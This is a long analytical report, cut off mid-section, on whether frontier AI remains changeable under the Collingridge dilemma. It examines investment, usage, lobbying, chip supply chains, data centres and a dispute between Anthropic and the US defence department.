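# Is Frontier AI Still in the Early Window of the Collingridge Dilemma?

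## What the Collingridge dilemma says and what counts as its early window

The Collingridge dilemma is that while a technology is young, people could change it easily but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm shows, the technology has spread so far that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

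Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now often cite the dilemma, and they draw opposite lessons from it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses it to defend the European Union's AI Act as early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to leave room for innovation. The paper contrasts the Act with the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which argues for holding back on rules and warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

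Collingridge's own example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time the harms were clear, the changes were hard to make. The debates of 1908 complicate this a little, because people already knew of one harm, dust. According to Hansard (1908), the record of the British Parliament, a speaker in the House of Lords that July said that one could easily work up a case about the "terrible scourge" on cottagers beside the road. A Royal Commission had suggested altering the structure of cars, treating the roads or regulating speed, but none of this concerned smog. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, dates the discovery that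 car exhaust caused the smog of Los Angeles to the 1950s, and remarks that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

Collingridge held that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. The information problem is that they lack this knowledge, and the control problem is that they cannot make the change without too much difficulty or expense. He thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma had relied on better prediction and were bound to fail, because the people who decide about a young technology do not even know the range of possible outcomes. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo with little difficulty or expense. He therefore did not regard the dilemma as proof that control is hopeless, as Eguiluz and colleagues also insist.

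Croy found a problem with Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes correctable. Doing so costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. Even Collingridge's remedy therefore requires some ability to predict. Croy concluded that knowledge comes by degrees, and that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. If that is right, there may be a period when people know enough to act and change is not yet too expensive. Parson thinks the history of environmental regulation supports this, at least for one large class of cases. New technologies often cause damage through old mechanisms, such as known pollutants from combustion, which regulators can understand without understanding the technology.

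### Entrenchment and the early window

Entrenchment is the build-up of investment, dependence, skills and interests that makes a technology hard to change. Collingridge traced it to technologies becoming dependent on one another, so that changing one requires changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare a technology in this state to a train on a track. Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009), in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, include routines and user habits alongside material investment and infrastructure. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) lists the social practices that users have built around a technology among the obstacles to changing it. Parson adds the groups that form around a product and want it to continue.

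Collingridge also described obstacles that most later writers leave out, and Genus and Stirling discuss several of them. One is competition, because firms or states racing along the same path concentrate on speed and stop looking at other paths. Another is scale, which he identified by long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He studied it in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build supply to match, and the forecast then looks correct because consumers use the supply. This makes a technology seem harder to do without than it is.

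Collingridge's measure was the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. It is a better guide than popularity to whether a technology is still in its early window, because a maker may be able to alter a product overnight even if millions of people use it, while a power station that serves one city may be very expensive to replace.

The early window is the period in which people can still redirect a technology fairly easily. Collingridge never said when it ends, and Liebert and Schmidt observe that he is not very specific about "early" and "late". He also didn't explain how to recognise a new technology. Croy gives the example of the electric car in 1990, which was new in one sense but had consequences far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The political theorist Langdon Winner set a much stricter standard in 1980. He argued that people have the most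 freedom of choice the very first time a technique is introduced, and that for practical purposes they lose it once they make their initial commitments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites this passage to justify studying the first US hearings on AI oversight. By Winner's standard, the window for the car had probably closed well before 1908, since Karl Benz had patented his more than twenty years earlier.

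This report defines the early window only by how easy a technology is to change. If "early" also meant poorly understood, the dilemma would be true by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether a technology could be both easy to change and well understood. Some people in the debate about AI believe that a technology can be both.

### Frontier AI and capability generations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model can carry out tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. A system, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, combines a model with the interface, tools and filters that users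 encounter.

"Frontier" describes a model's rank, so a model drops off the frontier when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. A capability generation is a set of new models that can do things their predecessors could not reliably do. A new version number alone therefore doesn't make a generation, and models from several companies can belong to the same one. Reliability is part of the definition because a model that manages a task one time in ten gives most users little to build on.

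These definitions fit poorly with Collingridge's picture, in which a technology has one early period and one late one. Someone who calls frontier AI young may mean the latest model, the latest generation or the whole line of development, and the three have different ages. Parson classed AI, along with nanotechnology and cloning, as a weakly defined technology, meaning that one word covers a range of capabilities with quite different risks. He argued that debates about such technologies tend to polarise and that rules for them tend to miss their targets. His example is the legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which further research easily got round.

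### What would change, who would change it and at what cost

Deciding whether the window is open therefore requires specifying what is to change, who would change it and how much cost counts as modest.

Whether the window is open depends on what is to be changed. That might be one model, which its developer could retrain or withdraw, or the conduct of developers, such as how they test their models and what they disclose. It might also be the structure of the industry, meaning how many firms can build such models and who owns the computers, or the direction of research. Suppose that a developer can change how its model answers medical questions within a few weeks, but no government can change the number of leading firms that year by any means voters would accept. The window is then open for one change and closed for the other, so two people who disagree about whether it is open may both be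 right. Rafols and colleagues found something similar in nanomaterials. A particle used in self-cleaning tiles or glass passes from a chemical company to a manufacturer, then to builders, estate agents and households, and the commitments people make at each step can lock in something different. They argued that early intervention in the laboratory could not be enough, and that governments should also work from the other end of the chain, for instance through housing regulations. AI also has layers, from chips to the institutions that use it, and these may become hard to change at different speeds.

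The word "we" makes it easy to forget who would make the change. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reviews a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas and finds "we" in it more than 400 times. He points out that states have power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a small number of companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Collingridge also asked whether "we" can control "our" technology, and Genus and Stirling put a *sic* after the "our". The remedies for dust in 1908 already needed car makers to change the cars, road authorities to change the surface and Parliament to change the speed limit. Those who can act while the window is open may also not intend to. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, argues that those with the most leverage to regulate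 AI have the least interest in using it.

Collingridge wrote "costly and slow", so the cost of control includes at least time as well as money, and an inexpensive change that takes ten years may be useless. Croy objected that nobody can justify the cost of control by looking at the technology alone, because control is worthwhile only if the mistakes would be bad enough. An expensive change may still be worth making, so a closed early window does not mean that change is impossible. Parson describes how advocates of pollution control usually lose the first round or two and then win, as the harm grows too large to dispute and engineers show that the remedy works. Societies do make these later, more expensive changes, though sometimes only after decades of damage.

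### Four positions on one grid

Once those matters are settled, the remaining questions are how much people know about the effects and how much the change would cost. Collingridge linked the two, but Parson treats them as separate conditions that vary from case to case, so a technology can face any of four combinations of them.

| | Low cost of change | High cost of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Little known** | "Still early" | "Both problems at once" |
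| **Much known** | "Iterative deployment works" | "Already late" |

The dilemma describes a technology that moves from "still early" to "already late", as the car did. People who hold that frontier AI is still early think that its effects are mostly unknown and that it would be easy to redirect. People who hold that it is already late think that its important harms are visible and that money, habit and dependence now make it hard to change.

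The other two positions both deny that a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become better known. Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems in steps so that developers can find and fix problems along the way. Its defenders claim that developers learn enough from each release, and soon enough, for problems to stay easy to correct. Civil aviation is a fair precedent. In Parson's account, competent organisations operate highly standardised aircraft and track small failures meticulously, so they learn without waiting for disasters. In the other position, "both problems at once", the technology has become hard to change and its effects are still obscure. CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are an example, because industry was already using them on a large scale when Molina and Rowland identified the harm in the 1970s. Anyone in this position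 faces what AI policy writers call the evidence dilemma, which is whether to act on limited evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late.

A technology can belong in several cells of the grid at once, depending on the harm and the remedy, so placing it takes care. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly. Parson counts it as a success, because engineers could build layers of safety into a small number of plants even though nobody could calculate the risks well. They disagree partly because Parson has in mind precautions inside the plants, while Collingridge was also concerned with the commitment to such large and inflexible plants. Knowledge also varies with the harm, since in 1908 people knew a good deal about dust and nothing about smog.

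### The policy window

A policy window is a period when politicians are ready to act, whether or not the technology is still easy to change. The early window depends instead on the technology and what has grown up around it, so either window can open or close without the other changing.

Policy windows often open late. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows that governments can act swiftly without a catastrophe on that scale, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He contrasts this with climate change, on which governments still find it difficult to act despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. More knowledge therefore does not reliably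 lead governments to act.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the "pacing problem" alongside the dilemma, though the two are different. The pacing problem is the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, which a faster parliament would ease. But in July 1908, even a parliament that could legislate quickly would have had no reason to pass a law about smog.

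## The case that AI is already entrenched

The claim that frontier AI belongs in the "already late" cell of the grid rests mostly on the money behind it and the number of people who use it. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Large investment and wide dependence make a technology expensive to change.
2. Frontier AI now has both.
3. The companies that profit from it can block changes they dislike.
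4. So the early window has closed.

Few would dispute that investment and dependence make change harder, since that is close to what entrenchment means. But this isn't enough to show that AI is already entrenched, because change can become much harder and still be manageable for those who have to make it. Someone could accept every premise and still think that a particular change, such as a rule on how companies test their models, remains feasible.

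Some of the writers whose work best supports this argument do not themselves conclude that AI is already entrenched. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation strongly critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that these companies have used AI to cement their power, but it also calls that power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, an essay for Harvard University's Ash Center, Widder and Hicks describe how promoters make a technology hard to remove, but they still see a small window for rejecting AI.

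### How much money, and whether money entrenches

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build many of the data centres in which developers train and run frontier models. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was expected to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the companies' own forecasts and shows that all four raised them between January and October.

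| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

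Investors have also put large sums into the companies that develop the models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Governments are committing themselves too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. In the United States, governments often help through tax relief. The AI Now Institute counted at least 32 states that subsidise data centres, and estimated that the Texas programme could cost the state $1 billion in 2025. Indiana passed a law in 2019, before the current boom, that exempts data centres from sales tax on equipment and electricity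 for up to fifty years. The institute estimated that a single very large site could save more than $1.7 billion in tax on its electricity over that time. An exemption that long outlasts the legislators who passed it, and companies that relied on it when they built will fight any attempt to withdraw it.

These enormous sums don't measure dependence on AI. The money has already been spent whether or not the technology changes, so the cost of a change depends on how much value the assets would lose. AI Now cites a figure of up to $1.4 billion to build a 100-megawatt data centre. If a law banned AI at such a site, but the building could earn nine-tenths as much from ordinary data storage, the owner would lose about $140 million. If the building had no other use, the owner would lose nearly the whole $1.4 billion.

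AI Now's evidence on this is mixed. Owners can convert ordinary data centres fairly easily, but the halls being built for AI chips give off much more heat and are harder to reuse. Technology companies lease part of their space and can let the leases lapse, as Microsoft did in 2025. Their minimum contracts with electricity companies last two years on average and have low minimum charges. They can therefore withdraw at a lower cost than the headline figures suggest. Withdrawing would be much harder for electricity companies, because they plan to spend billions on power stations and lines without long-term guarantees of demand, and their ordinary customers would keep paying if the demand never came.

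Forecasts of power demand also risk becoming self-fulfilling, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Industry analysts expected data centres to need about 80 gigawatts of extra power across the United States over five years, while one Texas utility reported requests for 82 gigawatts in its own area. Such requests are inflated partly because developers ask several utilities to supply the same project. Utilities also have a reason to forecast high, because growth attracts investors. If they build to meet these forecasts, somebody will have to find a use for the power. AI Now expects cloud companies to similarly use their market power to create demand for AI, to avoid writing off what they have built.

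### Whether markets could undo it

Frontier AI companies may not last in their present form, and if markets can reverse the investment in them, it has not locked anyone in. OpenAI, for example, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Landymore gives the quarter's operating loss as $13.5 billion.

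Growth then stopped, at least for a time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was almost unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash during the year and was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round.

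The largest companies have also felt some of this pressure. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in late October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

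None of this means the industry is about to collapse. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96 billion, or about 3% of revenue. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenue figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between their losses is too wide to be explained by accounting. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand for its computing capacity still exceeded supply.

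A crash would also do little to give society back control over AI, because it would shrink the industry without anyone choosing what the industry should do next, and much of what it had built would remain. AI Now notes that after the internet bubble burst in 2000, private equity firms bought underused data centres and sold them at a profit a few years later, when cloud computing took off. The prospect of losses is therefore a reason to doubt that today's companies are permanent, but a much weaker reason to think that AI would be easy to redirect.

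Asked about its slowing sales, OpenAI told Forlini that it was still "in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". That may be true of its earnings, but a company can become hard to regulate before it has made most of its money, as railway companies did when they had laid their track but had few passengers.

### Wide use and shallow use

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal warned that subscribers had not necessarily doubled from the 50 million OpenAI announced in February, because that figure left out business customers. The Chinese news site DoNews puts those customers at over nine million in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超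 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which makes the increase closer to 70% in about nine months.

These figures count ChatGPT's users but are weak evidence of how much those users depend on it. Someone who asks it for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. About eleven in twelve users pay nothing, and many of them could presumably switch to another service easily. Landymore writes that people inside OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that revenue had stalled because customers were not spending more on its products. Forlini also reports that Google's newest model was gaining market share. Customers who switch between suppliers don't depend on any one of them, though they may still depend on AI.

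Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that wide use means deep dependence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Better models change the economy only when someone turns them into useful applications that spread across industries. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

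If they are right, most of the entrenchment that matters is still to come. A bank or hospital that lets its staff use a chatbot can withdraw it next month, unless it has already redesigned its jobs, records and training around AI. But defenders of early action will point out that if AI spreads slowly and its effects appear only as it spreads, people will also be slow to learn what those effects are. Frontier AI would then be in the "still early" cell, with an information problem that lasts for decades.

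Narayanan and Kapoor presented their essay as a worldview and a median forecast, and allowed that they could be wrong. Consumer use in 2026 fits their view, since it has grown quickly but remains light for most people. Business use is harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic, which sells mainly to companies, increased its revenue by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, and firms do not usually pay that much for something they barely use. That does not show that they could not do without it, since a firm may spend heavily on a service and replace it the following year. How hard it is for users to switch away from particular layers of the AI stack, including the clouds and chips, is a separate question.

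On Widder and Hicks's account, a technology can become entrenched before it is very useful. They describe a familiar stage in which manufacturers and investors try to build a product into existing infrastructure and working routines early, often too early, so that later development will include it. They give the example of IBM, which reorganised its customers' offices to suit its computers. The further this integration goes, the harder it is to undo, so even a poor product can become entrenched. By this reasoning, a manager who rebuilds a department around AI because competitors are doing so creates the same dependence as one who does it because the tools work.

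Parts of their essay now look out of date. They wrote in 2024 that the bubble was slowly deflating, and the four largest spenders have since nearly trebled their investment. They also thought that large language models often lowered productivity, which is hard to argue now that AI agents can finish substantial programming tasks. But their account of entrenchment does not depend on the bubble bursting. They hold that some of the damage would last even if it did, because nobody can put the emitted carbon back in the ground, and that moving more infrastructure to the cloud creates ties that people will find hard to cut. They think there is a real chance to reject or alter a technology during the period of public criticism before its design settles, but that this chance is small and "sometimes unlikely".

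### AI Now's argument that the largest firms win either way

The AI Now Institute argues against expecting markets to loosen the industry's grip, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to a lesser extent Meta and Apple, have positioned themselves to gain under almost any outcome. The institute sums this up as "the house always wins" and examines the outcomes one by one.

If computing power stays scarce, companies that develop models must rent it from the cloud companies, which can charge more for it. If models come to need less computing, each answer costs less to produce, so people ask for more answers and total demand for computing may rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The cloud companies are paid for each answer, whoever built the model. If many firms can make equally good models, the advantage goes to those that already have customers. Google can put its model into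 its search engine, and Microsoft can put one into its office software.

A partial test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors evidently thought that cheap models would help the companies that owned the products and had the customers. Share prices moved as the argument predicts, but one day's prices are thin evidence about the structure of a whole industry.

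The remaining outcome is that demand for AI collapses, but AI Now argues that the largest firms have passed much of this risk to others. They can reuse some buildings and give up some leases. Electricity companies offer them favourable rates and may recover the difference from households. In Georgia, six increases in less than two years raised ordinary customers' bills by 37%, which AI Now attributes to demand from data centres. The firms also have stakes in their apparent rivals. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, and in early 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

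The institute wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were in prospect. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026 seems to contradict this. The largest firms have also proved less secure than the phrase about the house suggests. Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of value in a day because investors worried that AI, which it also sells, was taking business from its search engine, where growth had slowed to 12%. Still, Anthropic's success as an independent company also benefits Amazon and Google, as AI Now would have expected.

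AI Now's argument is strongest on who controls the industry. It gives good reasons to think that reducing the power of the big cloud companies would be expensive and slow for a government. It applies much less to how companies build and test frontier models. A cloud company that earns money on every query loses little if a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. So even if AI Now is right, the window may have closed only for changing who controls the industry.

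### Whether the companies can block change

The premise that companies can block change is about political power more than cost. AI Now's best-documented example comes from Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. In January 2025, legislators from both parties proposed several bills on data centres, covering oversight, transparency, environmental effects and who should pay for new electricity infrastructure. Technology companies opposed them, and a political action committee linked to the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, gave more than $100,000 to state legislators. All but one of the bills failed. The one that passed would only have allowed assessments of how data centres affect water and farmland, and the governor vetoed it as "unnecessary red tape".

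The companies clearly got what they wanted, but the case doesn't show how. The $100,000 shared among legislators is tiny by this industry's standards, and the governor may have believed his stated reason. Legislators may also have been thinking of the jobs and tax revenue they expected from data centres, in which case the industry's economic importance influenced them more than its donations did. And the bills dealt with buildings, water and electricity, not with what frontier models can do or how developers release them.

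Companies can also put pressure on states by threatening to build elsewhere. Meta's plan for a $10 billion site in Louisiana was a "non-starter" without an exemption from sales tax on its equipment, according to an investigation that AI Now cites. But the Microsoft executive who chooses sites told the *New York Times* that he could not think of a site decision that tax incentives had determined. AI Now concludes that states have more bargaining power than they use, because few places combine the right costs, climate and safety from natural disasters. If so, part of the companies' power to block change comes from legislators' belief in it, and that part would weaken if a few states refused to give in to the threats.

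Public opinion is the other reason to doubt that the blocking will last. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought too slowly. This agreement is unusual in American politics and gives politicians of either party a reason to act. AI Now also finds encouragement in the courts, where the US government proved in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search.

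Opinion of this kind is easy to overrate, because someone can think that AI is moving too fast, use it every day and vote on the price of food. The companies, by contrast, care about these laws more than about almost anything else a legislature does, and they follow the details. A large majority with a mild preference often loses to a small group with a strong one. But Parson's history of pollution control shows that the losers of the first rounds often win later ones, and the bills in Virginia may have been a first round. The poll therefore supports the view that a policy window could open, but it cannot show that the changes politicians might then make would be easy.

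### What would count as proof

Spending, user numbers and lobbying are all reasons to expect entrenchment. Direct evidence would be attempts to change frontier AI that had a definite aim, were made by someone with the authority to carry them through, and failed because the change would have imposed too great a loss on people who had come to rely on the technology. A bill that fails because legislators think the harm is small, or because it is badly drafted, is not evidence either way about whether the window is open.

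Virginia is a doubtful case by this standard. It is relevant to entrenchment, which includes the growth of interests that defend a technology. But disclosing water use costs a company little, so the failure to require it is evidence of the industry's political strength. A clearer case would be a government that ordered a department to stop using AI, then gave up because the department had lost the staff or skills to work without it. Another would be a state that stopped data centres from being built, then reversed the decision because its budget had come to rely on the taxes they paid.

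Changes made without much trouble would be evidence against entrenchment. Widder and Hicks mention a small example. When artists and other users objected to the software company Adobe's vague statements about training AI on customers' work, it quickly clarified that it would do so only in specific circumstances. Another example is Microsoft's decision to give up data centre leases, though that was the company's own choice. Neither company had strong reasons to resist the change.

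The standard could miss the most firmly entrenched technologies, because they may produce no failed attempts at all. Officials will not propose a change they expect to be ruinous, so there is no bill to count. To find such cases, a researcher would have to look earlier in the process for proposals that ministers or regulators dropped after estimating the cost, and check whether the estimates came from the industry the proposals would have affected.

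## How entrenched each layer of the AI stack is

Since 2025, governments, companies and users have made several attempts to change parts of frontier AI, and the results depended heavily on which part they tried to change. The AI stack behind a product such as ChatGPT consists of chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, the models that run there, the applications built on the models, and the institutions that use them. Each layer has its own suppliers, and switching suppliers is harder for customers in some layers than in others.

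### Chips and the software written for them

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, but a small number of plants produce virtually all the high-end ones, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Only a handful of firms supply the fast memory and the lithography machines that these plants need.

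Nvidia's customers also depend on its software. Engineers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to rewrite it before it runs well on another company's chip. This software lock-in persists even if a rival offers an equally good chip for less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for training for at least the next few years.

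The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to make this switch after regulators encouraged it to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, following the release of its R1 model in January 2025. Even with Huawei engineers on site, the team could not complete a training run for its next model, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The reported reasons were unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users).

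The next attempt went better. Before it released V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek spent months with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer rewriting parts of the model's code, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the larger version of V4 worked "out of the box" with popular open-source software on Nvidia's chips. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports the company's statement that these chips were already handling substantial live traffic, but gives no figure for their share. The same code runs on Nvidia's chips.

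A partial switch therefore took a very capable developer nearly two years, with official encouragement and the chipmaker's help. The switch may cover only inference, because Quartz (2026) noted that it is not known how much of V4's training used Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They call Huawei's software already mature, while Epoch AI calls it far less mature than Nvidia's. They may disagree partly because Shan and Patel have in mind what DeepSeek's engineers can do with the software, and few companies have engineers like that. AI may also be making such moves faster. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to adapt software to a chip "from months to weeks", according to Firstpost.

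Better software would still leave China short of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2. The figure could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, which would still be only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

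Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of that chip found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. China's main alternative to Nvidia has thus relied on some of the same few factories. Huawei is now using more Chinese parts, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

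A layer this concentrated is hard to replace because buyers who want to leave Nvidia have to find or create another supplier. It can still be easy to regulate, since a government only has to impose conditions on the existing suppliers, and their customers can't escape those conditions by buying elsewhere. US export controls work this way. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculated that allowing the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

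Only a few governments can control the supply of advanced chips, chiefly the United States and those with the key factories and toolmakers. Using that control may weaken it, because Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have a stronger reason to build a supply chain outside American control. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, thinks that losing track of new chip production would be difficult to reverse. Controlling chips is also a better way to limit training than use. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

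### Data centres and the clouds that own them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some of the largest frontier developers mostly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Building a replacement data centre takes years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a directory of data centres, dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the start of operations in the first AI building to June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and the site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far. Meanwhile, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continues, the record will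 grow more than tenfold in the two years a newcomer needs to finish a building.

A developer that only wants to rent data center space from a different owner can move faster. Anthropic uses a site at New Carlisle that it shares with Amazon, as well as Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a rival developer of frontier models. It can therefore use one owner's offer to bargain with another, at least while the owners have space to sell.

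Contracts can make such a move harder. The AI Now Institute reported that in spring 2025, after OpenAI had won the right to use other clouds, it was still paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and ran the only cloud through which other companies could build on OpenAI's models. The two companies have since renegotiated, which suggests that these contracts are easier to change than the buildings. Smaller clouds don't offer much independence from the large ones. CoreWeave, which Nvidia has backed, depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft that it was trying to compete with.

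Governments can steer this layer through planning permission, electricity and tax, although legislators in Virginia failed to pass most of their bills to do so. Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps governments. Cottier and Bye could tell from the rooftops which of Horinger's buildings probably held AI chips and, from the blur of the cooling fans, which were running. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, which makes it much easier to track.

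### Models and two natural experiments

Buyers have more choice at the model layer. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed models from seven developers as frontier models in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Two events that did not begin as research projects show how hard it is to replace one model with another.

The first involved the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*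 (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

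This was a demanding test because the military had already built Claude into many of its systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic made the test easier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to supply models at nominal cost, with help from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took, according to The Washington Times (2026).

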